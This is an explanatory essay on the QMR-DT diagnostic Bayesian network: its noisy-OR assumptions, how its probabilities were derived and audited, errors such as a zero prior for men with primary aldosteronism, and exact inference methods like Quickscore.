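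Suppose that myeloma also raises calcium in 80 percent of patients, so that each disease alone makes 40 percent of patients weak. Among patients with both diseases, 96 percent have raised calcium and half of those, or 48 percent of the total, are weak. The noisy-OR gives a higher figure, 1 − 0.60 × 0.60, or 64 percent, because it treats the diseases as two independent chances of weakness, even though the second disease adds little to the risk once the first has raised calcium.

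QMR-DT assumes that every finding is an effect of a disease, which is false for much of a patient's history. The network has arrows from heart attack to a history of smoking and to a history of diabetes, although both come before the heart attack and help cause it. These arrows make smoking and diabetes independent in a patient known to have had a heart attack. In reality, learning that such a patient is diabetic makes smoking less likely, because the diabetes helps explain the heart attack.

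Reversed arrows can also make diseases compete when they should not. If heart attack and lung cancer both have arrows to smoking, then confirming lung cancer in a smoker lowers the probability of a heart attack, as if the cancer had explained the smoking, even though smoking is still just as bad for the patient's heart. Shwe and colleagues avoided this problem for age and sex by making the disease priors depend on them, but they left the arrows reversed for the rest of the patient's history.

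### Do the simplifications change the diagnosis?

There is some evidence that leaving out states such as raised calcium does less harm than the examples suggest. In *Abstraction in Belief Networks* (1995, reissued 2013), Provan used a more detailed network for liver and bile duct diseases, which had such states in a middle layer between diseases and findings. Adding them had taken two extra person-years. Provan removed the middle layer from parts of the network by multiplying the link strengths along each path from a disease to a finding, which produced a two-layer graph like QMR-DT's. He then generated artificial patients from the detailed network and compared the probability each version gave to the true diagnosis.

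The two versions gave the true diagnosis almost the same average probability. With four diseases and only the patient's history, it was 0.801 in the two-layer version and 0.799 in the detailed one. With all the test results, it was 0.9997 in both. Acute viral hepatitis was an exception, with average final probabilities of 0.012 and 0.004. Provan also mentions a related experiment that found that reducing four grades of severity to present or absent did not significantly harm accuracy.

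This is reassuring but limited, because each of the networks Provan tested had only two to four diseases, while a patient in QMR-DT may have any of 534. His analysis shows that the errors grow as more diseases and findings share a middle state. The two-layer version tends to overestimate the probability of diseases that share a middle state, as myeloma and hyperparathyroidism do, and to underestimate the probability of a disease that produces several findings through one. These errors may partly cancel in an average, but not necessarily for a particular patient. The artificial patients also fit the detailed network's other assumptions exactly, which real patients don't.

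The QMR-DT project later built a richer liver network, which *Knowledge Engineering for Large Belief Networks* (Pradhan, Provan and colleagues, 1994, reissued 2013) describes as the project's second stage. Diseases in this network can be absent, mild, moderate or severe, and the noisy-MAX, a generalisation of the noisy-OR, combines their effects. The network covered only one area of medicine, and the developers of its knowledge base had judged that converting the rest of INTERNIST-1 in the same way would be too much work.

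Assumptions about how diseases combine matter far more. Heckerman and Shwe, in *Diagnosis of Multiple Faults* (1993, reissued 2013), tested three models with QMR-DT's probabilities on 20 difficult cases from the *American Journal of Medicine*. The "simple Bayes" model assumes the patient has exactly one disease. The "multimembership Bayes" model allows several but assesses each one separately, so the fact that one disease explains a finding never makes another less likely. According to the paper, QMR's scoring works much the same way. The third model was QMR-DT's own noisy-OR.

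In the first case, the noisy-OR model gave five diseases a probability above one half, and the simple Bayes model gave none. The multimembership model, using the same underlying numbers, put 43 of the 50 leading diseases above one half.

Heckerman and Shwe conclude that the noisy-OR agreed best with the final diagnoses overall, though they judged this from charts and give no summary score. But it was often wrong. In three single-disease cases, it ranked the correct diagnosis 74th, 116th and 212th. They suggest that some of this disagreement with the final diagnoses may be unavoidable, because the evidence available at the time may have favoured another disease. Even so, a committee of specialists could have approved every number in the knowledge base without learning whether a patient probably had no diseases, five or 43.

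### What a clinician would see in the graph

Doctors can easily spot some of the model's assumptions. They will notice that an arrow from heart attack to a history of smoking has cause and effect reversed. They can also see that cirrhosis in the model is either present or absent, with no grades of severity.

In *Problem Formulation as the Reduction of a Decision Model* (1990, reissued 2013), Heckerman and Horvitz say of their own diagram that the noisy-OR assumption is "not shown in the network". The arrows would look the same if every finding had a full probability table. A reviewer has to learn about the assumption from the documentation, then check whether each pair of diseases that share a finding cause it by the same route. With about ten arrows per finding, there are at least 180,000 such pairs.

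Missing arrows are also claims, and there are far more of them to check. QMR-DT's 534 diseases and 4,040 findings allow about 2.16 million possible arrows, and the network includes fewer than 2 percent of them. Nearly all of the 2.1 million omissions are obviously right, since nobody expects gout to cause a heart murmur. But an arrow left out by mistake looks the same in the graph as one left out correctly. The best way to find mistakes is probably to list everything known to cause a finding before looking at the graph, then compare the list with the arrows.

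*A Probabilistic Reformulation of the Quick Medical Reference System*, the 1990 report on QMR-DT by Shwe, Middleton and colleagues, describes a case in which a missing connection misled the program. A patient with thyroid papillary carcinoma, a cancer of the thyroid, had a raised level of the thyroid hormone T3. QMR-DT ranked subacute thyroiditis, an inflammation of the gland, first and the cancer 57th, because the network has an arrow to raised T3 from thyroiditis but not from the cancer.

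A gap like this can badly distort the results of a model that multiplies probabilities. If thyroiditis raised T3 in half of patients and the leak were 0.001, that one finding would favour thyroiditis over the cancer by about 500 to 1. QMR also could not attribute the raised T3 to the cancer, but it ranked the cancer second, apparently because its penalty for an unexplained finding was small compared with the rest of the evidence.

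The patient was taking an oral contraceptive, which the doctors who wrote the case meant to account for the raised T3. QMR-DT lists contraceptive use as a finding and has no arrows between findings, so it could not represent that explanation. A thyroid specialist checking the cancer's profile would have found no error in it.

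## Where did QMR-DT's numbers come from, and could anyone check them?

QMR-DT has 40,740 link strengths, but nobody estimated 40,740 probabilities. Dedieu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Learning noisy-OR Bayesian Networks with Max-Product Belief Propagation*, describe its graph as "created by domain experts", and it would be easy to conclude that experts also judged the strength of each arrow. They did choose the arrows. But the strengths are conversions of INTERNIST-1's frequency ratings, which have only five levels, so the whole network uses just five different link strengths. (Pathfinder's builders did ask an expert for probabilities directly.)

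### Five link strengths

Shwe and colleagues asked Miller what range of probabilities each frequency rating stood for, then used the middle of each range. A rating of 1 became 0.025, 2 became 0.20, 3 became 0.50, 4 became 0.80 and 5 became 0.985.

The ratings took far more work than the conversion. The knowledge base took more than 20 person-years to build, and its frequencies came from published cases. The conversion was based on how one developer interpreted five short phrases, such as "occurs rarely in the disease" for a frequency of 1. If his range for that phrase was too high, every link with that frequency is too strong.

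The conversion loses the most detail at the two ends of the scale. If the range for a frequency of 1 starts at zero, a midpoint of 0.025 puts its upper end at 0.05. Findings that occur in one patient in 20 and in one in 1,000 then get the same link strength, which is 25 times too high for the rarer one. At the other end, a frequency of 5 in QMR-DT implies that 15 in every 1,000 patients lack the finding. If only one in 1,000 lacks it, a negative result counts far too weakly against the disease.

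A clinician can find some problems without looking up any cases. The published profile for alcoholic hepatitis rates the frequency of the three ranges of raised SGOT, a liver enzyme, as 3, 3 and 2. These ratings convert to probabilities of 0.50, 0.50 and 0.20, which add up to 1.20. A single test result can fall in only one range, so the probabilities for one test can't add up to more than 1. The ratings may still make sense if a patient's SGOT moves from one range to another during the illness.

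Checking a link strength against the evidence is harder, because the reviewer needs to know which articles it came from. According to Miller, contributors compiled their profiles on handwritten spreadsheets until 1988. QMR-DT used the profiles from about 1986. A later program, QMR-KAT, recorded the sources for each entry, how strongly each source supported it, and counts such as 15 of 31 patients. It could average the counts to suggest a frequency.

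With records like these, a reviewer can trace a rating back to actual patients. A probability model could also have used proportions from the records directly, without the five levels. If 10 of 31 patients have a finding, the proportion is 32 percent, but the conversion from levels to probabilities has to make it 0.20 or 0.50.

Myers tested each new INTERNIST-1 profile on an artificial textbook case, then on harder published and local cases. When the program missed a well-documented diagnosis, he performed what Miller calls an "autopsy on the system", looking for gaps in the knowledge base. To avoid tuning the profiles to the test cases, he filled a gap only if the medical literature supported the change. The team analysed about 2,000 cases over the project's first two decades and reran the textbook cases every two or three years.

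They also compared each new profile with those of similar diseases. If the profile of systemic candidiasis, a fungal infection, had no findings for the urinary and genital organs but the profile of widespread tuberculosis did, someone would return to the library to check whether candidiasis should have them too.

These checks were well suited to finding missing links, but probably less good at finding frequencies that were wrong for QMR-DT's purposes. INTERNIST-1 used a finding's frequency in its score only when the patient lacked the finding. QMR-DT also uses the link strength based on that frequency when the patient has the finding, so a wrong frequency could have done no harm in years of INTERNIST-1 cases and still distort QMR-DT's diagnoses.

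### Priors from hospital discharges

Shwe and colleagues based the priors on figures from the US National Center for Health Statistics for about 192,000 patients discharged from short-stay hospitals in 1984. The hospitals had classified diagnoses with standard codes, which closely matched INTERNIST-1's disease names in only about 60 percent of cases.

When an INTERNIST-1 disease covered several codes, the team added up the discharges for those codes. When a code was broader than the disease, they used the code's count as an upper limit. They then looked for gross outliers among the priors and changed them using their own clinical experience. The paper does not list the priors they changed, so a reader can't tell which came from counts and which from judgement.

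The highest priors were 0.02, for asthma, angina and diabetes. The lowest was 0.00002, for ectopic ACTH syndrome, in which a tumour produces a hormone that normally comes from the pituitary gland.

The team also adjusted each prior for the patient's age and sex:

P(disease | age, sex) = P(disease) × [P(age | disease) / P(age)] × [P(sex | disease) / P(sex)]

Each bracket divides a group's share of patients with the disease by its share of all patients. Women accounted for 4,000 of the 5,000 discharges for primary biliary cirrhosis, a disease of the small bile ducts. If half of all patients are women, the bracket for sex is 0.80/0.50, or 1.6, for a woman and 0.20/0.50, or 0.4, for a man. A woman's prior is therefore four times that of a man of the same age.

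This formula assumes that men and women with a disease have the same age distribution, which is false for any disease that tends to affect men earlier. It also assumes that age and sex are unrelated among all patients. That is doubtful in a hospital, where many of the young adults are women giving birth. Shwe and colleagues acknowledged that the two assumptions are inconsistent with each other. They made both assumptions because the statistics gave discharges by age and by sex, but not by both together.

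The age groups didn't match either. The statistics had a group aged 45 to 64, while INTERNIST-1 divided patients at 55. The team assumed that discharges were spread evenly across that age range and assigned 53 percent of them to the younger group. For a disease that becomes more common with age, this assumption makes the prior too high in the younger group and too low in the older one.

Priors are in one way the easiest of QMR-DT's numbers to check, because a hospital can count its own patients and compare. A doctor in an outpatient clinic would probably find different figures, because the priors came from hospital discharge statistics, which probably understate diseases that rarely require admission. Shwe and colleagues also warned of possible biases in how hospitals recorded diagnoses, but considered the statistics a reasonable first approximation.

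### A disease that no man could have

One of these priors was badly wrong. The first version of QMR-DT gave men a prior of zero for primary aldosteronism, a disease in which the adrenal glands produce too much aldosterone, a hormone that raises blood pressure. The disease affects both men and women.

The error came from the way the team filled gaps in the statistics. When the number of discharges for one sex was too small to report, they subtracted the other sex's figure from the total. This worked for primary biliary cirrhosis, where 5,000 discharges in total and 4,000 among women left 1,000 for men. For primary aldosteronism, the total and the figure for women were both 3,000, so the subtraction gave zero for men.

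There were probably some men. The figures appear to be rounded to the nearest thousand, so 2,600 women and 400 men would have produced the same entries. The statistics listed the number of men as negligible, which became zero in the subtraction.

A very small prior would have done much less harm. Suppose a man's prior probability of having the disease is one in 100,000, and his test results are 100,000 times as likely with the disease as without it. His posterior probability is then about 50 percent. With a prior of zero, it stays at zero whatever the results are, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the results. The leak probabilities can't help, since they allow for findings without a known cause but don't raise the disease's prior above zero.

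The team discovered the error only when a test case failed. They were using teaching cases from *Scientific American Medicine*, a continuing education service for doctors, and the correct diagnosis in case 45 was primary aldosteronism. In a footnote to the evaluation, the second part of the 1991 paper, Middleton, Shwe and colleagues report that four versions of their program gave the disease a posterior probability of zero. The only exception they mention is a version in which they had deliberately given every disease the same prior of 0.001.

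To repair the prior, they assumed 1,000 discharges among men. The smallest number the statistics reported was 2,000, so they supposed that an unreported number lay between 0 and 2,000 and took the midpoint. This let the program consider the disease in men, but the new figure was still a guess. The 3,000 discharges among women and 1,000 among men also added up to more than the reported total of 3,000.

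They then ran case 45 again. The case does not appear in the paper's table of the 23 cases used for the evaluation, and the paper does not explain why. A reader of only the table and the main text would not learn that the program had once completely ruled out the correct diagnosis.

A specialist in hormone diseases would have immediately recognised the zero as a mistake, but only if she had looked at the prior for men. With two sexes and the three adult age groups in the published hepatitis profile, 534 diseases have 3,204 adjusted priors. A computer could have searched them all for zeros in moments, without any medical knowledge.

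Test cases are a much less reliable way to find errors like this. Of the 62 cases the team received, only 41 had diagnoses that the program covered, and some of those shared a diagnosis, so they could have revealed a zero prior in only a small fraction of the 534 diseases, and only if the patient was of the affected sex.

### Leak probabilities from one physician's judgements

The closest thing in INTERNIST-1 to a leak probability was import, a rating of how much a finding needs to be explained. Shwe and colleagues reasoned that a finding with a high import is usually due to an important disease, and one with a low import often has a minor cause or none. They therefore wanted to estimate, for each level of import, how often an important disease is the cause when a patient has the finding.

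Blackford Middleton, a physician on the team, made the estimates. He worked through 44 randomly chosen findings, about ten for most levels of import. For each finding, he listed the important and the less important diseases that could cause it and estimated how often it was a false positive. He then judged the probability that an important disease was the cause.

Shwe and colleagues fitted a straight line relating Middleton's estimates to the findings' import. Import accounted for 41 percent of the variation in the estimates (r² = 0.41), so findings with the same import often received quite different ones. The team had not yet determined whether this was due to errors in the estimates, differences between types of finding or something else. Since only Middleton had made the estimates, they also could not tell whether another physician would have agreed with him.

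The line gives a share, s, of each finding's occurrences that are due to important diseases. The leak probability follows from this share and from how often the diseases in the network cause the finding:

leak probability = P(a disease in the network causes the finding) × (1 − s) / s

Suppose the diseases in the network cause a finding of import 3 in 1,000 of every 100,000 patients. The fitted share for import 3 is 0.65, so those 1,000 patients should be 65 percent of everyone with the finding. About 1,538 patients therefore have the finding, 538 of them for some other reason. This gives a leak probability of 0.01 × 0.35/0.65, or about 0.0054. The table gives the leak probability for each level of import when the diseases cause the finding in 1 percent of patients.

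| Import | Share due to important diseases | Leak probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.0156 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.0092 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.0054 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.0027 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.0009 |

These figures look more precise than they are. The standard error of the share for import 3 is about 0.10. A share one standard error lower would raise the leak to 0.0082, and a share one standard error higher would reduce it to 0.0033. For import 5, adding one standard error gives a share above 1, which is impossible.

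The formula also makes the leaks too low, because it ignores diseases missing from the network. QMR-DT had only 534 diseases. INTERNIST-1's developers thought they would need about 750 to cover internal medicine, and they had chosen the imports as if all of these were already in the knowledge base.

Suppose that, in the example above, the missing diseases cause the finding in another 300 patients. Important diseases then account for 1,300 patients, and at a share of 0.65, another 700 should have the finding from other causes. The leak has to cover those 700 as well as the 300 with missing diseases, so it should be 0.01, about twice what the formula gives.

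The leak formula has another weakness when a disease is rare. The smallest leak probability in the network is 0.000000058, or about one in 17 million. Findings with this leak include a blood culture that grows *Francisella tularensis*, the bacterium that causes tularaemia. The formula makes the leak tiny because the disease is rare, but a laboratory probably mislabels samples far more often than once in 17 million, however rare the disease. Middleton considered false positives when he judged the 44 findings, but the formula does not use a separate false-positive rate for each test.

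A clinician would find most of the leak probabilities very hard to check. The largest is 0.153, for a fast heartbeat, and she could at least consider whether 15 percent of people with none of the network's diseases would have one. But half of the leak probabilities are below about 0.0002. To check one of these by counting, she would need tens of thousands of patients known to have none of the 534 diseases, and published case series describe people who are ill.

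Even if a reviewer found a good estimate, she might not know which number to correct. A leak depends on the priors and link strengths of every disease that can cause the finding, so an error in any of them can make the leak wrong. If she corrects a prior, she also has to recalculate the leaks that depend on it.

### Would other physicians have built the same profiles?

Miller and his colleagues tested whether a disease profile depended on who wrote it. In *Evaluating Consensus Among Physicians in Medical Knowledge Base Construction* (Giuse, Giuse and colleagues, 1993), seven internists at seven sites independently wrote a profile of acute perinephric abscess, a collection of pus around the kidney. They had the same 109 articles, and Miller says they all used QMR-KAT. Each internist listed the findings that occur in the disease and estimated how strongly each finding predicts the disease and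 how often patients with the disease have that finding.

All seven chose the same finding 78.6 times more often than chance would predict. Exactly six did so 9.8 times more often than chance, and exactly five did so 1.6 times more often. Everyone was most likely to include the findings that occur in the largest proportion of patients.

Giuse and colleagues concluded that, with suitable guidance, physicians can extract information from the literature reproducibly. Miller goes further and suggests that any physicians with adequate expertise and standard methods should arrive at the same profile.

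The result is encouraging, but we can't tell from "78.6 times" how much of the profile the physicians agreed on. If each physician had picked half of the possible findings at random, all seven would have chosen a given finding about 0.8 percent of the time, so 78.6 times that would mean unanimous agreement on 61 percent of the findings. If each had picked a third, the same multiple would mean unanimous agreement on less than 4 percent.

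These figures also measure agreement about which findings belong on the profile, and therefore which arrows QMR-DT has, but not agreement about the ratings. If one physician rates a finding's frequency as 2 and another rates it as 3, they agree that there should be an arrow, but the first gives it a strength of 0.20 and the second 0.50.

The shared set of articles probably also helped the physicians agree, since their choice of supporting articles was significantly related to how well they agreed with the majority. Contributors to INTERNIST-1 usually chose their own articles, so their profiles may have varied more than those in the study.

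Profiles also need updating. In *Evaluation of long-term maintenance of a large medical knowledge base*, Giuse, Giuse and Miller (1995) asked five physicians who had not built the original knowledge base to update 15 QMR profiles. A review group then modified each update, and the study treated the group's version as correct. This is a sensible way to measure how a profile changes, but it doesn't test whether the final ratings match what happens in patients.

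Miller estimates that the known findings for a typical disease change by 1 to 3 percent a year. At that rate, keeping QMR-DT current would mean reviewing roughly 400 to 1,200 links every year.

### Learning the numbers from patient records

Shwe and colleagues hoped to replace expert estimates of the priors with local data as it became available. Researchers can now go much further and learn the links between diseases and symptoms from electronic records. *Learning a Health Knowledge Graph from Electronic Medical Records* (2017) describes an attempt to do this with 273,174 patient records. A program picked out the diseases and symptoms in each record, and the researchers used them to fit three kinds of model, including a noisy-OR network like QMR-DT.

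They fitted the models by maximum likelihood, choosing the numbers that made the recorded combinations of diseases and symptoms as probable as possible. With this method, no expert has to rate frequencies, and the numbers aren't limited to five values.

The noisy-OR has an advantage here because it considers all of a patient's diseases together. If many patients with diabetes also have heart failure, for example, breathlessness will be common among patients with diabetes. A method that considers one disease at a time may then link breathlessness to diabetes, whereas a noisy-OR model can attribute it to the heart failure.

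It performed significantly better than the other two models, both against physicians' opinions and against a set of links that Google had compiled by hand. In the comparison with physicians, at the setting where it found 60 percent of the links it should have found (recall), 85 percent of the links it proposed were correct (precision).

This is impressive for an automatic method, especially one that used only rudimentary techniques to extract the diseases and symptoms. But a clinician would still need to look for missing links, and precision and recall don't measure whether the strengths of the links are right. Records can make those strengths misleading. If a doctor never asks about headaches, the record won't mention one, and a program that treats the omission as a negative finding will make the link to headache too weak.

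A strength learned from records is also harder to check against the literature. A reviewer could look up the articles behind a QMR-KAT rating, but to check a learned strength, she would need the same confidential records or a comparable set from another hospital.

### Profiles written by language models

Large language models, which learn to generate text from very large amounts of it, can also produce disease profiles. In *Reframing AI for Rare Disease Recognition* (2026), two experts reviewed a language model's profiles of four rare diseases, including myasthenia gravis, which weakens the muscles, alongside reports on the same diseases from NORD, a rare-disease organisation. They didn't know which texts came from the language model, and graded each from 1 to 5 for factual accuracy, completeness, usefulness and how well it captured what is distinctive about the disease.

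Blind grading like this is a fair way to compare profiles written for doctors to read, but a diagnostic network also needs frequencies. A profile may correctly state that myasthenia gravis causes drooping eyelids, and get a high grade for accuracy, without saying whether this happens in 50 percent of patients or 80 percent. A builder could ask the language model for that figure too, but to check the answer, a reviewer would still have to find a series of patients and count how many had drooping eyelids.

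## Why is the exact answer usually out of reach?

Exact inference means calculating the posterior probabilities that QMR-DT's stored numbers imply, without approximation. The most direct method, brute force, adds up the probabilities of all 2^534 (about 6 × 10^160) combinations of diseases.

Shwe and colleagues estimated how long the exact calculation would take on a hypothetical computer that does 100 billion multiplications a second, more than 30 times the speed of a Cray supercomputer of the time. Just calculating the prior probability of every combination of diseases, before considering any findings, would take more than 10^144 years. A computer ten million times faster would still need more than 10^137 years.

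The number is so large because a patient can have several diseases at once. If every patient had exactly one disease, there would be only 534 possibilities, and thirty findings would take about 16,000 multiplications. Pathfinder makes this assumption, so it needs little computation for exact inference, but the assumption would often be false in internal medicine.

### A proof about the worst case

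Gregory Cooper, who also worked on QMR-DT, proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. It is therefore very unlikely that any method, brute force or otherwise, is fast for every network.

NP is a class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check. For example, it may be hard to write a hospital rota that respects everyone's leave and working hours, but it is easy to check whether a finished rota does. "Quick" means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would also give a quick method for every problem in NP. Despite decades of trying, nobody has found a quick method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists, although nobody has proved it.

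The NP-hardness of exact inference is a result about the worst case. Any exact method will probably be slow for some networks and some sets of findings, but not necessarily for a particular patient. A patient with one positive finding is easy to diagnose exactly, even in QMR-DT. Approximate inference is also NP-hard in general, but Jaakkola and Jordan warn against concluding that the two are equally hard in practice. They point out that engineers routinely get good approximate answers to fluid mechanics problems they can't solve exactly.

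### Why exact methods worked for MUNIN

MUNIN, a Bayesian network for nerve disorders, has more than 1,000 nodes and allows a patient to have several disorders at once. According to Shwe and colleagues, standard exact methods still work on it because of how its nodes are connected. It has about 2,500 arrows, or 2.5 per node, while each finding in QMR-DT has about ten arrows.

The standard methods, often called junction tree algorithms, divide a network into overlapping clusters of nodes. A program does the sums within each cluster and passes the results to neighbouring clusters, so it never has to list every combination of states for the whole network. But it must still consider every combination within a cluster, and each extra yes-or-no node doubles the number of combinations. The running time therefore depends mostly on the size of the largest cluster.

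All the possible causes of a recorded finding have to go into one cluster, because evidence about one cause can change the probability of the others by explaining away. D'Ambrosio (1994, reissued 2013) reports in *Symbolic Probabilistic Inference in large BN2O networks* that some findings in QMR-DT have as many as 150 possible causes. A single finding with that many causes creates a cluster of 151 nodes.

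Jaakkola and Jordan measured the clusters for 48 difficult cases from hospital case conferences. The median size of the largest cluster was 151.5 nodes, which gives about 4 × 10^45 combinations. That is far fewer than 2^534, but still far too many for any computer.

### How Quickscore works

Unlike the junction tree method, Heckerman's exact algorithm, Quickscore, uses the noisy-OR. Its run time depends mainly on the number of positive findings rather than the number of diseases.

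Negative findings are easy because the noisy-OR lets a program deal with each disease separately. In the earlier example, disease A affects 1 percent of patients and has a link strength of 0.80, while disease B affects 10 percent and has a link strength of 0.20. The probability that A doesn't cause the finding is 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.20, or 0.992, because A is either absent or present without causing the finding. For B, the probability is 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.80, or 0.98. The leak is 0.01, so the probability that the finding is negative is 0.99 × 0.992 × 0.98, or about 0.962.

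Multiplying out the sums for A and B would give four terms, one for each combination of the two diseases, so a program can multiply the sums and get the same answer as brute force without listing the combinations. In QMR-DT, it multiplies 534 such sums instead of adding up 2^534 terms. Each additional negative finding adds little work because it changes only the second part of each sum.

A positive finding is harder because its probability is one minus a product, which doesn't separate into a factor for each disease. Heckerman's solution is to rewrite positive findings in terms of negative ones. For two findings:

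P(both positive) = 1 − P(first negative) − P(second negative) + P(both negative)

The equation works like counting the patients who have both findings. We start with everyone, subtract those without the first finding, and subtract those without the second. This subtracts patients with neither finding twice, so we add them back once. Every probability on its right-hand side is now easy to calculate.

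Suppose A also causes a second finding with a link strength of 0.50, B causes it with a strength of 0.20, and its leak is also 0.01. A patient has both findings.

| Findings taken as negative | Leaks × factor for A × factor for B | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | +1.0000 |
| First | 0.99 × 0.992 × 0.98 | −0.9624 |
| Second | 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.98 | −0.9653 |
| Both | 0.9801 × 0.991 × 0.964 | +0.9363 |
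| **Probability of both positive findings** | | **about 0.0085** |

In the last row, the factor for A is 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.20 × 0.50, because if A is present it has to fail twice.

To find the posterior probability of A, the program repeats the calculation assuming that A is present. The factors for A become 0.20, 0.50 and 0.10, and the four contributions add up to 0.415. Multiplying by A's prior of 0.01 gives 0.00415, the probability that a patient has A and both findings. Dividing that by the 0.0085 from the table gives a posterior of about 49 percent, up from 21 percent with only the first finding.

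The general formula, for a set of positive findings F⁺ and a set of negative findings F⁻, is:

P(F⁺, F⁻) = Σ (−1)^|S| × P(all findings in S and F⁻ are negative)

The sum runs over every subset S of the positive findings, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of findings in S. The probability inside the sum is a product, as in the table:

P(all findings in S and F⁻ are negative) = Π (1 − leak of f) × Π [(1 − pᵢ) + pᵢ × Π (1 − qᵢf)]

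Here f runs over the findings in S and F⁻, i runs over the diseases, pᵢ is the prior probability of disease i, and qᵢf is the strength of its link to f.

A third disease would add one more factor to the three rows that treat a finding as negative. A third positive finding would double the number of rows to eight. Eighteen positive findings produce 262,144 rows, each with a factor for up to 534 diseases, so nobody could check the sum by hand. A reviewer could compare the result with that of a second program written by someone else. Two correct exact programs should agree apart from rounding, whereas two runs of a random simulation will usually differ a little even when both work properly.

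A method that is exact on paper still needs careful programming, because rounding errors can be a problem. The 0.0085 in the table is a small difference between much larger numbers. If a patient's findings together have a probability of 10^−20, a program that adds and subtracts terms close to 1 with 16 digits of precision can lose the answer entirely.

Quickscore also depends on some of QMR-DT's least realistic assumptions. Heckerman warns that it has no straightforward extension to diseases that depend on each other, or to findings that still depend on each other once the diseases are known. A cardiologist might reasonably ask for an arrow from aortic stenosis to heart failure, but the original Quickscore would not work with that arrow added.

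### How many findings are too many?

On a Macintosh desktop computer from around 1990, Quickscore took about a minute for nine positive findings. Each additional positive finding doubles the time, so a patient with 18 would take 512 times as long, or about eight and a half hours. Heckerman also tried it on 400 classic cases that the QMR team used for testing, and it finished a quarter of them in 15 minutes or less each.

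He suggested that when time is short, the program could process the most important findings first. If it stops early, its answer is exact for the findings it has processed but ignores the rest. The doctor would need to know which ones it had left out.

*Variational hybridization and transformation for large inaccurate noisy-or networks* (2016) compares how the computation required by the three methods grows. Each method needs an amount roughly proportional to 2 raised to some number. The table applies this to the conference cases, which have a median of 36 positive findings.

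| Method | What the exponent counts | Exponent | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Diseases in the network | 534 | 6 × 10^160 |
| Junction tree | Nodes in the largest cluster | 151.5 (median) | 4 × 10^45 |
| Quickscore | Positive findings | 36 (median) | 7 × 10^10 |

In the late 1990s, Jaakkola and Jordan put the practical limit of exact methods at roughly 20 positive findings. Only four of their 48 conference cases fell within that limit, and Quickscore took an average of 27 seconds on those four. They estimated that it would average 50 years on the conference cases.

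The basis for the 50-year figure is unclear. If computing time doubles with each positive finding, the reported timings imply about six weeks for a case with 36 findings and nearly four million years for the largest case, which had 61. The mean for all 48 cases would then be far more than 50 years. With exponential growth, the few largest cases dominate the mean, so it is a poor guide to the time needed for a typical patient.

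A modern desktop computer is probably about a million times as fast as the 1990 Macintosh. At that speed, Quickscore would finish the 18-finding case in about 0.03 seconds and the median conference case in a little over two hours. Two hours is too slow for a consultation, but fast enough for a researcher checking an approximate answer.

The computing time still doubles with each additional positive finding, so a computer a million times as fast can handle only about 20 more findings in the same time. The case with 61 findings would still take more than 8,000 years. Faster hardware has therefore moved the limit from fairly ordinary patients to the most complicated ones, for whom a doctor is most likely to want help.

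### Later exact methods

Quickscore goes through every subset of the positive findings, even when some have no causes in common. Suppose 20 positive findings fall into two groups of ten, and no disease can cause findings in both groups. A program can then deal with each group separately, which takes 2 × 1,024 terms instead of 1,048,576.

A patient's findings rarely separate so neatly at first. D'Ambrosio's method starts with the findings that have the most possible causes, because these are the most likely to connect the others. In one conference case, 17 findings initially formed a single group. After the program processed several of them, the remaining ten split into groups of five, four and one.

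He tested the method on ten teaching cases from *Scientific American Medicine* and ten harder conference cases, with a nominal limit of 20 minutes each. It finished eight teaching cases, the largest with 17 positive findings, but only one conference case, which had 24. Extrapolating from Heckerman's time of one minute for nine findings, he estimated that Quickscore would manage about 14 in half an hour. This suggests that his own method was faster, but he cautioned that the two programs ran on different computers.

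D'Ambrosio also noticed that the findings that make exact calculation hardest are typically the least useful for diagnosis. If 150 diseases can cause a finding, it connects large parts of the network but does little to distinguish those diseases. These findings are also very common, so a program can't assume that a patient won't have them.

Takikawa and D'Ambrosio (1999, reissued 2013), in *Multiplicative Factorization of Noisy-Max*, rewrote the noisy-OR so that general exact algorithms could take advantage of it. They add a hidden node between each finding and its causes, which replaces the finding's large probability table with a product of small ones. They report that this let them answer queries exactly in QMR-DT and in a network that uses the noisy-MAX.

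One entry in each finding's new table is −1, which can't be a probability. The posteriors are still correct because the negative entries serve the same purpose as the minus signs in Quickscore. But a clinician who read the rewritten network would find numbers with no medical meaning. To audit such a program, she would have to check the original network and rely on a proof that the two are equivalent.

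In *Exploiting Evidence in Probabilistic Inference* (2005, reissued 2012), Chavira, Allen and Darwiche took the patient's findings as fixed and compiled the network into an arithmetic circuit, a list of the additions and multiplications needed for that patient. They tested this on random networks about the size of QMR-DT, with 600 diseases and 4,100 findings. With 29 positive findings, compilation took about 17 minutes on average. The circuit then computed the posterior probabilities of all 600 diseases in 0.3 seconds.

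The circuit could be useful for an audit, because a specialist who doubts a link strength can change it and get new posteriors almost immediately, without recompiling the network. But these test networks were probably easier than QMR-DT, because every finding had 11 possible causes, chosen at random, which is far fewer than 150.

The largest reported case is far bigger, with 2,560 positive findings on an anonymised version of QMR-DT with 570 diseases. Li, Poupart and van Beek (2014), in *Exploiting Structure in Weighted Model Counting Approaches to Probabilistic Inference*, turned the network into a logical formula whose solutions each have a numerical weight. The total weight is the probability of the findings. Programs that add up these weights are good at splitting a formula into independent parts as they run, and theirs took 25 seconds.

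This doesn't show that the problem is solved, because the test used the findings that are easiest to compute with. Li and colleagues sorted the findings by their number of possible causes, set the 2,560 with the fewest causes to positive, and set the rest to negative. A finding with only one possible cause adds almost no work, because the program can include it in the factor for that disease. No real patient has 2,560 positive findings, and many have findings such as fever, which many diseases can cause.

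The 25 seconds also covers only the probability of the findings. Each disease's posterior would need another calculation with that disease assumed present. If each took as long as the first, all 570 diseases would take about four hours.

Li and colleagues' experiments on random networks show that the number of positive findings alone is a poor guide to how hard a case is. Each network had 500 diseases and 500 findings, and each finding had six possible causes. With 55 positive findings, the program solved all 30 test cases within an hour. With 60, the better of its two versions solved 27 and the other only 17. Sixty findings with overlapping causes can therefore be harder than 2,560 chosen to have few overlapping causes. Li and colleagues didn't test the conference cases, so we can't tell from their results how long those would take.

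## What do the approximate algorithms compute, and can a user tell when they are wrong?

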